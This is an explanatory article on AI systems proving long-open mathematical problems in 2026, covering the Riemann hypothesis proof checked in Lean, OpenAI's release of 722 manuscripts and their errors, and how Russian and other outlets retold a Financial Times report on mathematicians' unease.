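# AI proofs that mathematicians cannot follow: the Financial Times report of November 2026 and the dispute behind it

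## What the Financial Times reported

In late November 2026 the *Financial Times* published a report by Michael Peel on mathematicians and artificial intelligence. Over the previous six months AI systems, chiefly from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, had settled a series of mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. Specialists found many of the proofs hard to follow, and nobody had read some of them. Peel described how this affected two number theorists at Imperial College London, Dongryul Kim and Ana Caraiani, and also reported on colleagues who were enthusiastic about having the answers.

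On his web page, as of April 2026, Kim describes himself as a fifth-year doctoral student at Stanford, advised by Richard Taylor and Pol van Hoften and due to arrive at Imperial College in September. His supervisor in London is Caraiani, a professor of mathematics. Kim works on number theory and algebraic geometry, particularly geometric objects important to the Langlands programme, a large network of conjectures linking number theory with other branches of mathematics.

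In October OpenAI announced a proof of the rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a geometric problem about higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. According to a Russian translation of Peel's report, ИноСМИ's *Крик души ученых* (2026), the result let Kim remove some awkward technical details from his work. Kim told Peel that as a matter of mathematics he was glad to see the problem solved. But he did not know whether anyone had fully understood the proof, and he thought this left mathematicians in a strange position. Peel added that the result still lacked confirmation and that OpenAI had offered no clear, accessible explanation of why it was right.

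Mathematicians often rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. They may cite a dozen in a single number theory paper, because they assume that someone, such as the author, a referee or a specialist who needed the result, has worked through each proof carefully. Kim could not assume this about OpenAI's proof. If it has a gap, any simpler paper that rests on it has the same gap. And if he wanted to use the method on a related problem, he might find nobody who could explain how it works.

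The most famous problem in Peel's report is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the gap between the true number of primes below any given point and the number that theory predicts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but no paper setting out the argument.

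Peel treated this result as a supposed proof, still under examination, though he noted that members of the Lean community already had full confidence in it. He could have put it more strongly. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who build and maintain Lean and its library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of volunteers had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Kim's difficulty was partly that nobody had vouched for the proof in his case. This proof has been vouched for as strongly as possible, but mathematicians are still in an odd position because, as Pagel (2026) observes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, "No human has read the 17 million lines".

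On 6 October, in the same month as the Hodge result, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, including proofs of several long-standing problems. Peel reported that experts had found impressive work there, but also papers with mistakes and papers so convoluted that they were close to unreadable. Ten days after the release, seven specialists in computer-checked proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that mathematicians' reactions ran "from excitement to frustration", while agreeing that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems. By mid-November a sign error had forced the retraction of three of the papers, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard. That small number includes only the errors that somebody has found, and errors are hard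 to find in a paper that hardly anyone can read.

Peel named three worries about these developments: people might lose their place in research, it was unclear who owned ideas, and results that nobody fully understands might have little practical value. Kim's case is evidence against the last worry, at least in a simple form, because he had found a use for a proof that he suspected nobody understood.

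Caraiani's view is harder to place on either side. She grew up in Romania and won repeatedly at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school pupils. She told Peel that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people had built. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) similarly cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Caraiani wanted mathematicians to celebrate the achievement while insisting on human control over the subject's future and human understanding of it. *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* (Мамров, 2026), a summary for the Russian news site Vesti, reports that she also spoke of the need to know why a result holds and of her unease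 at the growing influence of AI companies on scientific institutions.

Her own working habits have changed little. Peel found her in Imperial's Huxley Building with a couple of computers and a board on which she and her students try out ideas. She checks proofs and gets standard technical results with a free OpenAI model for researchers, but calls this use modest. She thinks she should do the mathematics herself, and that it would be wrong to sit and ask a computer to do it for her.

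Marcus du Sautoy, Simonyi Professor for the Public Understanding of Science and a professor of mathematics at Oxford, voiced no such reservations. At an event in London, he said he was delighted by what AI was doing to mathematics. He said it had helped him resolve a conjecture he had worked on for forty years, and that without it he would have died not knowing the answer. Alpöge sounded similarly positive. He recalled working closely with Claude on the Riemann proof, and said the model suddenly became faster and more skilful towards the end. By Mamrov's account, he also said it was strange to be in a period when answers often arrive before explanations.

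Kim, like du Sautoy, is pleased to have his answer, so the two are not opponents. But du Sautoy was comparing an answer with a lifetime of not knowing. Kim must build on answers like this one in the career ahead of him, so it matters a good deal to him what a proof contains besides its conclusion.

### Conjectures, proofs and Lean

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that mathematicians believe or suspect to be true but have not proved, and it can turn out to be false. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry, in a social media post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from that post.

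A proof turns a conjecture into a theorem. Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, which are arguments written for human readers in ordinary mathematical prose, with the routine steps left out. For example, an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might run as follows.

> An even number is twice a whole number. Let m and n be even, so that m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). This is twice a whole number, so m + n is even.

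Even this proof has gaps. It doesn't explain why 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b) or why a + b is a whole number, though any reader can supply both reasons. The gaps in a research paper are much wider. A phrase such as "it is easy to see" may replace steps that take an afternoon to work out, and occasionally the missing steps contain a mistake.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do the checking by hand, but there are so many steps that mathematicians leave it to software. They were doing this before the current wave of AI. Hales's examples include the four-colour theorem, on the colouring of maps, and the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, which he proved.

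Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, together with the program that checks them. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013. Other systems of the kind exist, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. In Lean, the statement about even numbers and its proof can look like this:

```lean
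import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, mul_add]⟩
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, positive, negative and zero, and ∃ means "there exists". Everything from "theorem" to ":=" is the statement. Its two assumptions, labelled hm and hn, are that m is twice some whole number a and n is twice some whole number b. The conclusion is that some whole number c exists with m + n = 2c. The rest is the proof. The two "obtain" lines pick out a and b, and the last line gives a + b as c. It then justifies the equation by replacing m with 2a and n with 2b, and applying "mul_add", the rule that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. The prose version gave no reason for this step. Deleting "mul_add" from the last line produces an error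 message, because without it the two sides do not match.

The rule comes from Mathlib, which the first line loads. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, written largely by volunteers, and Taylor says it is the main reason to use Lean. People writing a new formal proof can use anything in it instead of starting from the axioms. The library also contains precise statements of some famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement, so it was already clear exactly what Alpöge's proof had to establish.

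Everything else in Lean depends on the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each logical step. Commands such as "obtain" and "rw" are conveniences for the author, which Lean expands into a fully explicit proof for the kernel to check. This is useful for AI mathematics because the kernel rejects a bad step whether a person or an AI wrote it, and however unreliable the author is.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended one. If somebody mistyped the conclusion above as "∃ c : ℤ, m + n = c", it would assert only that the sum of m and n is some whole number, which is true of odd numbers as well. Lean would accept a proof of this, and a careless reader might think that the theorem about even numbers had been checked. Less crude mismatches occur in practice. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) copied to the social network Mathstodon, Buzzard counted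 290 OpenAI results with Lean code and found that in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did; it had only supplied some code with each paper.

Buzzard therefore proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a proof "is checked in Lean". Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove the theorem in question, and not just a similar one? And does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? The last problem is unlikely but possible, since Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Mathematicians usually guard against this by running the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that passes all four tests is about as certain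 as anything in mathematics, and probably more certain than one in a typical journal article, which two or three busy referees may have read.

### Correct and understood

A proof is correct if each step follows from what came before and the last step is the statement to be proved. Understanding a proof means seeing why the statement is true, including which ideas are central to the argument, where each assumption is needed, and what would happen if the statement were slightly different. A proof is either correct or incorrect no matter who reads it, but some people may understand it better than others.

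The prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows a reader both that the statement is true and why. The reader sees the factor 2 come out in front of the bracket and that nothing depended on its being 2, so the same argument shows that the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3. For the Lean version, the kernel confirms only that the proof is valid, without giving this explanation.

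Mathematicians have accepted that the Riemann hypothesis is proved but are still waiting for an explanation of the proof. In the statement that certified it, the signatories declare "full confidence" in the result and look forward to work by other mathematicians that will help to explain its new ideas. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of Alpöge's announcement that, if the code held up, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Mathematicians accepted it within a day. By 26 November, Brumfiel (2026) was asking in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, a piece for the American broadcaster NPR, whether anyone would ever understand the proof.

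A formal proof can be very long and still rest on reasoning that people can read. In October the company Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. It runs to 43.1 million lines of Lean, more than twice as many as the Riemann proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues followed a proof that about a hundred mathematicians had written over several decades, in thousands of journal pages. Few people will read the code, and few need to, because they can find the reasons in those papers, whereas Alpöge released no such papers.

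Mathematicians have also long had to deal with arguments that they understand but that are incorrect. In the same project, Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems on which the classification depends, and had to take another route. Specialists had presumably read that argument and thought they followed it.

As Peel described Kim's case, the proof had not been confirmed, and nobody was known to understand it in full. A successful check in Lean would confirm the proof but would not help anyone understand it. That might be enough for Kim's immediate purpose, because he needs to cite the Hodge result, and a correct proof establishes it whether or not anyone can explain the proof. He would need more than confirmation if he wanted to learn from the proof, adapt it, or teach it to a student.

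### Timeline

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change in mathematics to around the middle of May 2026. Pagel has tried to measure it using Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems. She counts about three famous problems solved a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. The main events up to Peel's report are listed below.

- May: An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry that had been open for 80 years, as Pagel recounts.
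- 20 July: Alpöge posts his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5; Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post.
- 10 August: Anthropic reports that Claude has failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but has found a lesser new result along the way.
- 4 September: Anthropic announces a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard, who was at work on his own, offers congratulations in Xena's *FLT* (2026).
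- 8 September: OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, hours after Tristan Buckmaster has posted about related work with Alpöge; Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records the sequence.
- 11 September: Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal publish a declaration on AI companies and mathematics, which Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, introduces as one of the signatories.
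- 6 October: OpenAI releases its 722 manuscripts.
- 16 October: Avigad and colleagues warn against a rush to formalize all of mathematics.
- 26 October: Axiom Math announces the Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups.
- Around the end of October: Mathematicians meet at the Royal Society in London, where Ben Green of Oxford warns that "much of what we value is under threat", as quoted in Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*.
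- 12 November: Buzzard publishes his four questions about Lean proofs.
- 20 November: Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day he and Buckmaster release a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down with no outside force.
- 21 November: The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the Riemann proof.
- 24 November: OpenAI announces a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how much work it takes to multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4, as Pagel notes.
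- 26 November: Du Sautoy speaks in London.
- By 28 November: The *Financial Times* publishes Peel's report, which Мамров summarises that Saturday afternoon.
- 29 November: ИноСМИ publishes its Russian translation.

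## How other news outlets retold the report

Eight Russian outlets retold Peel's report, seven of them on Saturday 28 November 2026 and the last on Sunday morning. No retelling in English or Chinese is known, although outlets in both languages covered the same dispute from other sources. Outlets in Spanish, Hindi, Korean or other languages may also have run the story.

The coverage was also partly routine. Russian news sites regularly summarise foreign newspapers in short items whose headlines open with the paper's name. Ведомости's *FT* (2026), from the business daily Vedomosti, and RT на русском's *FT* (2026), from the Russian-language service of the broadcaster RT, are both such items. Vedomosti also summarised a *Guardian* story about billionaires close to Donald Trump that day, and a Bloomberg story about Elon Musk's fortune, which RT summarised too.

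The eight outlets may not all have read the *Financial Times* for themselves. Vesti published at 15:41, the news site Life at 15:45, the online newspaper Wek at 16:30 and RT at 16:36. Vesti, Life and RT quote Kim's central remark in identical Russian, which separate translators would be unlikely to produce. RT and Wek both link to the comments section of Peel's article in the newspaper's app, which is an unusual page to link to. Some of these outlets probably copied one another or worked from the same earlier summary.

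Three of the eight outlets are state media. Vesti belongs to the state broadcaster VGTRK, and the Russian government finances RT. ИноСМИ (InoSMI), which translates the foreign press and published the fullest version of Peel's text, is part of the state news group Rossiya Segodnya. Life carries a notice that it receives funding from Russia's digital ministry. Moscow's city government bought the weekly Argumenty i Fakty in 2014. Vedomosti and the business news company RBC are private. Ownership does not seem to have affected the tone much, since RT had one of the mildest headlines and Vedomosti one of the strongest.

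### The headlines

| Outlet | Date | Headline in translation | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesti | 28 November | Mathematicians were unable to understand AI's proofs of the theorems of the century | Mathematicians failed to understand several proofs |
| Life | 28 November | There is an answer but no explanation: AI has put mathematicians in an unaccustomed position | The answers came without explanations |
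| Argumenty i Fakty | 28 November | Mathematicians find themselves in a difficult position because of AI | AI has caused mathematicians some unspecified difficulty |
| Wek | 28 November | Mathematicians do not always understand the proofs that AI finds | Mathematicians do not understand some of the proofs |
| RT | 28 November | FT: mathematicians have run into difficulties in understanding proofs from AI | The proofs are hard to understand |
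| Vedomosti | 28 November | FT: mathematicians cannot explain AI's proposed solution to problems | Mathematicians have no explanation to give |
| RBC | 28 November | FT: AI's solutions to long-standing problems alarm mathematicians | Mathematicians are alarmed |
| InoSMI | 29 November | Scientists' cry from the heart: neural networks have solved the problems of the century. But nobody understands how | Nobody at all understands |

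Kim was talking to Peel about only one proof, OpenAI's Hodge proof, and said only that he did not know whether anyone understood it. Someone he had never heard from might understand it.

Vesti's headline replaces Kim with mathematicians in general, and the one proof he discussed with several. It also presents his uncertainty as a failure. The Russian verb it uses, "не смогли", normally describes people who tried and failed, but Kim had not described anyone trying. Vesti quotes him correctly below the headline, so the exaggeration would mainly mislead people who read only the headline. The headlines in Wek and RT fairly summarize what Peel reported about AI proofs in general, but not what Kim said about this proof.

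Even Kim's quotation varies between translations. Vesti, Life and RT quote him as saying he does not know whether anyone understands the proof "even today", while InoSMI has him saying he does not know whether anyone has understood it in full. InoSMI's version leaves open the possibility that specialists have each understood a part, as often happens with a long and technical proof.

InoSMI's own headline is the most dramatic of the eight, but the title in the page's metadata is the much calmer "Mathematicians in the age of the artificial intelligence revolution". The site has done this before. On 1 November it ran a translation from *The Atlantic* under the headline "I no longer sleep at night", while the page title describes a mathematician peering into the future of AI. At the end of August it headlined a *Washington Post* article "The end of mathematics" and added that AI had robbed scientists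 of their main work, while the page title says only that the field may be the first in which AI replaces people. In all three cases the text came from a foreign publication, and a reader could easily take the headline for that publication's own.

### Three claims checked

Peel described the Riemann proof as still undergoing checks, and InoSMI and Wek repeated this. That description was about a week out of date, because the Lean and Mathlib communities had published their joint statement on 21 November. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives the time as 21:55 in Beijing, in *Lean与Mathlib社区正式确认Alpöge与Claude合作的黎曼猜想形式化证明正确* (2026). InoSMI and Wek mention that some members of the Lean community were fully confident in the result, which makes a formal joint statement sound like the opinion of a few individuals.

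Vesti, Life and RT leave out even that much, and call the proof "supposed". They also report, correctly by Peel's account, that OpenAI's Hodge proof has not been confirmed. Readers of these short articles will probably conclude that nobody has checked either proof. Wek goes further and says in its opening lines that specialists often cannot check whether such proofs are correct, although Lean had just checked one that was far too long for any specialist to read.

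In *小螺号｜AI证明了黎曼猜想？* (罗, 2026), a comment piece for the *Beijing News*, Luo Yidan observed on 23 November that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Luo wrote that the machine had marked the paper but human beings had not yet signed it. However, the institute awards the prize under its own rules and can take its time without casting doubt on the proof.

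Life reported that the Riemann result had not yet won wide recognition from the scientific community. Life seems to have added this itself, since Peel's account of the proof, as InoSMI translates it, contains no claim that strong. The claim also does not match what mathematicians were saying. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, said he was 98 to 99 per cent sure the proof was right, according to Huxiu. He said this at a press conference that ended just before the joint statement appeared. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the proof a great contribution to number theory.

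According to Luo, the Fields medallist Yu Deng told reporters that 250,000 pages could not possibly be readable, and declined to comment until there was a version that people could at least struggle through. Deng objected to the proof's length but did not suggest that the proof was wrong. Life would have been right to say that the proof was not yet widely understood.

The remaining claim is that researchers do not know how the solutions were obtained. Vedomosti put this in its summary, and InoSMI's "nobody understands how" can be read the same way. Kim's phrasing may have caused the confusion. In the versions that Life and RT quote, he starts to talk about how the problem was solved, then breaks off to wonder whether anyone understands the proof. When mathematicians talk about how a problem was solved, they usually mean the argument, but a newspaper reader is more likely to think of what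 happened inside the computer.

Following a proof is different from knowing where it came from. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that 8,633 is 89 times 97 without knowing how the factors were found. With the Riemann hypothesis, people know roughly how Alpöge obtained the proof but lack a readable account of the argument. He worked on it with Claude, and Luo reports that it took them less than six weeks.

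Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, even when the answer is a two-line proof that a schoolchild can follow. If researchers learned exactly how OpenAI's model worked, Kim might still find its Hodge proof impossible to read. A clear exposition of the proof would let him use it even if nobody understood the model.

RBC also wrongly told readers that dozens of leading mathematicians had already come out against AI. It was most likely referring to the September declaration by 25 Fields medallists. The version Tao published acknowledges that language models have become dramatically better at mathematics, and it criticizes the companies. *Le Monde* ran the French version under a headline about how far the aims of AI companies and mathematicians diverge. Tao has no general objection to AI, and a mathematician could sign the declaration and still use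 these models every day.

### What the short versions left out

The shorter retellings are gloomier than Peel's report. Vesti, RT and Wek omit Marcus du Sautoy and his enthusiasm for AI. Wek also drops Ana Caraiani and replaces both with a general sentence about some researchers who see AI as a way to speed up science and others who fear for independent mathematical thinking. It then adds that Dmitry Chernyshenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, had said on the same day that AI would not fully replace people in science in the near future, though it was already changing how they do research.

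Vesti gives more space to Caraiani, including her worry that the AI companies' influence could increase inequality among researchers. It also reports her view that mathematics was never only about proving results. She sees it as building structures and understanding them, much as one tries to understand the universe. Her view explains better than Vesti's headline why an unread proof might trouble a mathematician.

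Life and RT illustrated the story with AI-generated pictures. Life credits its picture to ChatGPT, which is made by OpenAI, the company that produced the proof Kim was worried about.

### The same dispute in English and Chinese

Other journalists covered the subject before Peel or independently of him. The Irish Times' *The end of maths as we know it?* (2026) appeared on 19 November, the day before Alpöge announced his proof, and reported that mathematicians were worried while technology firms boasted of solving problems without human involvement. Pagel's essay of 30 November discusses the same worry from inside the profession. She describes two of the Clay Institute's problems as "claimed solved", so the Russian press was not alone in this sort of caution.

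In China, the question of whether people could understand the proof came up within days of the Riemann announcement. In the headline, Luo calls it a proof that only machines can read and asks what the point of it is. Luo recalls that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to about 130 pages and took two years to get from announcement to publication, and wonders how long people would need for 250,000 pages. Luo also borrows from a story by the science fiction writer Liu Cixin, in which an advanced civilisation generates every possible Chinese poem but cannot find the good ones because it has no feeling for poetry. The comparison is not quite fair to Alpöge and Claude, who produced one proof and showed that it was correct. But Luo separates the question of whether the proof is correct from whether anyone understands it, a distinction missing from several of the Russian headlines.

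The Chinese coverage may also contain a mistake. Both Luo and Huxiu treat the 250,000 pages as the length of the proof in human language. *The Week*, a news magazine that summarizes other outlets' reporting, gives the same figure as another measure of the 17 million lines of code. That works out to 68 lines a page, about what one would expect from code printed in small type. If *The Week* is right, the pages are the printed code and would be no easier to read.

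*The Week* covered the dispute on 4 December in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). Like the Russian items, the article relies on another news organisation, in this case the BBC. It opens by reporting that the Clay Institute is unsure whether to pay its prize to somebody who used AI. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules dated from before AI and that "we haven't decided".

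Forshaw's headline, published thirteen days after the joint statement, refers to "AI's proof", but the line beneath it still refers to an Anthropic employee's "claim" to have solved the problem. The article is more careful than Vesti or InoSMI about whether mathematicians can understand the proof. A picture caption describes them as "trying to make sense of" it, which leaves open whether they will succeed.

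## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI uploaded 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased AI model, to openai/math, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each about one problem or a few closely related ones, and include the Hodge proof that helped Kim. The collection probably offers more evidence than any other on how often AI-written mathematics is wrong and how hard it is to read.

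According to repository figures cited in Constantin's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of its chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 a result. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem alone, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

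Most of the attempts failed. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 235 claimed complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

OpenAI said it had Lean proofs of the main result for 300 (about 42%) of the 719 manuscripts left after some early withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge. The 42% is a share of manuscripts, not problems, and some families of related manuscripts are large. For example, the family on building a computer out of flowing liquid has nine.

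### What OpenAI supplied and what it withheld

Each result came with a manuscript, and some also had Lean code. OpenAI promised to keep every earlier version public when it corrected a paper. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these "reasoning traces", although they are compressed accounts of what the model did. They found prompts for only those ten results.

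OpenAI kept the model private. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, written in haste, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the system's design, training or failure rate. The figure of 4,000 problems partly addresses the failure rate, but it covers only how often the model failed to produce a publishable result, not how often it produced a proof that looks right but is wrong.

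A reader can check a proof without the model's reasoning summary, but the missing summaries matter more to someone who wants to understand the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 families on prominent problems, describes a manuscript on the equations of fast-moving charged particles. One of the manuscript's main devices resembles earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim, which the reasoning summary cites six times but the manuscript never mentions. Someone with only the manuscript would miss the most useful background reading, and OpenAI released most of the manuscripts without summaries.

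OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could have problems, and its catalogue of formal proofs marks their review status as "unchecked". According to a report in *China Science Daily*, *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), the company said it was following the advice of AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians, to publish without waiting for people to check or even understand everything.

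### Checking a result that has a Lean proof

One of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently even approximately. The manuscript comes with a Lean proof in 475 files. Readers can skip nearly all of these files, but they need to do several other things before relying on the proof.

The first is to find out which theorem the code proves. In 19 of the 38 families that Xie surveyed, the repository had Lean code for a headline result. In five others it had code only for a companion result or supporting lemmas. For example, one manuscript on sets of measurements in quantum theory concludes that a six-dimensional system has exactly three of a certain kind, but the Lean code shows only that there are at most five. OpenAI's catalogue omits at least four of the Lean proofs that Xie found.

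Next the reader compiles the code and looks for gaps. The command "sorry" makes Lean accept a statement whose proof is missing, and an author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) puts the number of findings at more than 350, so a reader would want to use software to search for these gaps. But a plain search for "sorry" will raise false alarms, because OpenAI supplies "challenge" files that state a theorem and leave its proof blank, with the proof in a separate file. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that in an earlier OpenAI release these files let a separate program, Comparator, recheck the proofs. In the October files that Xie inspected, OpenAI had switched off an optional further check by another program, nanoda, which a cautious reader would switch on.

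Neal McBurnett did this mechanical part for every formal proof OpenAI supplied. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded the proofs and checked that each was internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". He put his tools and results on GitHub, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word that Lean accepts the proofs. His work also shows that this kind of checking requires little expertise, since he covered hundreds of theorems from all over mathematics without following the arguments. But he did not test whether the formal theorems match the ones in the manuscripts, and his check does not cover manuscripts without Lean code.

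Matching the theorems is the last job and the only one that requires a mathematician. The reader has to compare the Lean statement with the manuscript's and then look up the definitions behind it, which may be spread over many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-led project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, of which a reader needs to examine 14. It also gives an example from the October release. The manuscript HyperbolicObstruction requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's notes acknowledge. Omitting a condition can make a theorem stronger if the condition is an assumption, or weaker if it is part of the conclusion.

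Even careful people make mistakes when translating theorem statements into Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics (2026)* covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. People translated the statements by hand and reviewed them, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. The audits also found seven papers with a missing assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the published theorem was false.

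AI can help compare informal and formal statements but cannot yet replace a human reader. Qiu and colleagues gave six language models 197 pairs of such statements, and the best model judged 83% correctly. None of the pairs came from OpenAI's repositories, which lacked the development history that the test required. An AI reading found the formal statement faithful for 17 of Xie's 19 families with headline Lean proofs. That is encouraging, but Xie compiled no code, and a model that misjudges one pair in six could easily have missed a mismatch.

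### Checking a result without one

Without a Lean proof, a person has to read the argument, follow each step, confirm that every cited theorem exists and applies, and repeat any calculation the conclusion depends on. Some of the manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. Xie describes arguments with nested limits and many parameters, in which finding the central idea can mean tracing connections across many sections.

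Some of the manuscripts rely on others. One, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its argument relies on other OpenAI manuscripts, including one on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, a statement in number theory. The Fontaine–Mazur manuscript also has no Lean proof, and it relies on an August preprint by J. A. Thorne that had not been refereed. A specialist could therefore find every page of the Hilbert manuscript sound and still not know whether its theorem is true.

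Long calculations can also make a manuscript hard to check. A topology manuscript on the Kervaire invariant problem at the prime three contains about 1,700 lines of calculation and a computation with 23,384 unknowns. It has a section on reproducibility but comes with no code, so a reader who wanted to check it would have to write the program again.

### The errors so far

On 7 October, less than a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Within days the company had also revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics, and they are right that human authors often correct their preprints too.

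Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts is only 2.4%, but the proportion is much higher among manuscripts that somebody has examined closely. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) describes an audit of eleven of the manuscripts with OSVerify, a checking tool made by his collaborators. One AI agent breaks a proof into parts and suggests possible errors, and another decides whether each error is real and how serious it is. Liu reports that the tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven, and that experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

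Liu has an interest in the tool's success, and the eleven manuscripts are not a random sample, because they all concern central problems. Still, errors in all eleven make it hard to believe that the other manuscripts contain only a handful of mistakes. The main conclusions survived, which matters just as much because it suggests that the typical error in the release is a repairable step and that the theorem usually remains true.

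If OSVerify found no errors, that would not prove the manuscripts correct either. In a test on research-level problems that deliberately used weak AI models, it caught 58% of the invalid solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Extra training raised the share caught to 62%. Stronger models should do better, and Liu used one for the OpenAI manuscripts.

### How the papers read

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but found the paper unintelligible. According to the passage that theHigherGeometer quotes, he told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". He already knew and cared about the problem, so he was presumably well placed to follow the paper.

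Other specialists praised the release for its mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The manuscript shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker result than the full hypothesis, which Alpöge proved six weeks later. Kontorovich was praising the theorem, not the writing, which a person had edited for readability, as Constantin notes. OpenAI released most of the manuscripts as the model had written them, and nearly all came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

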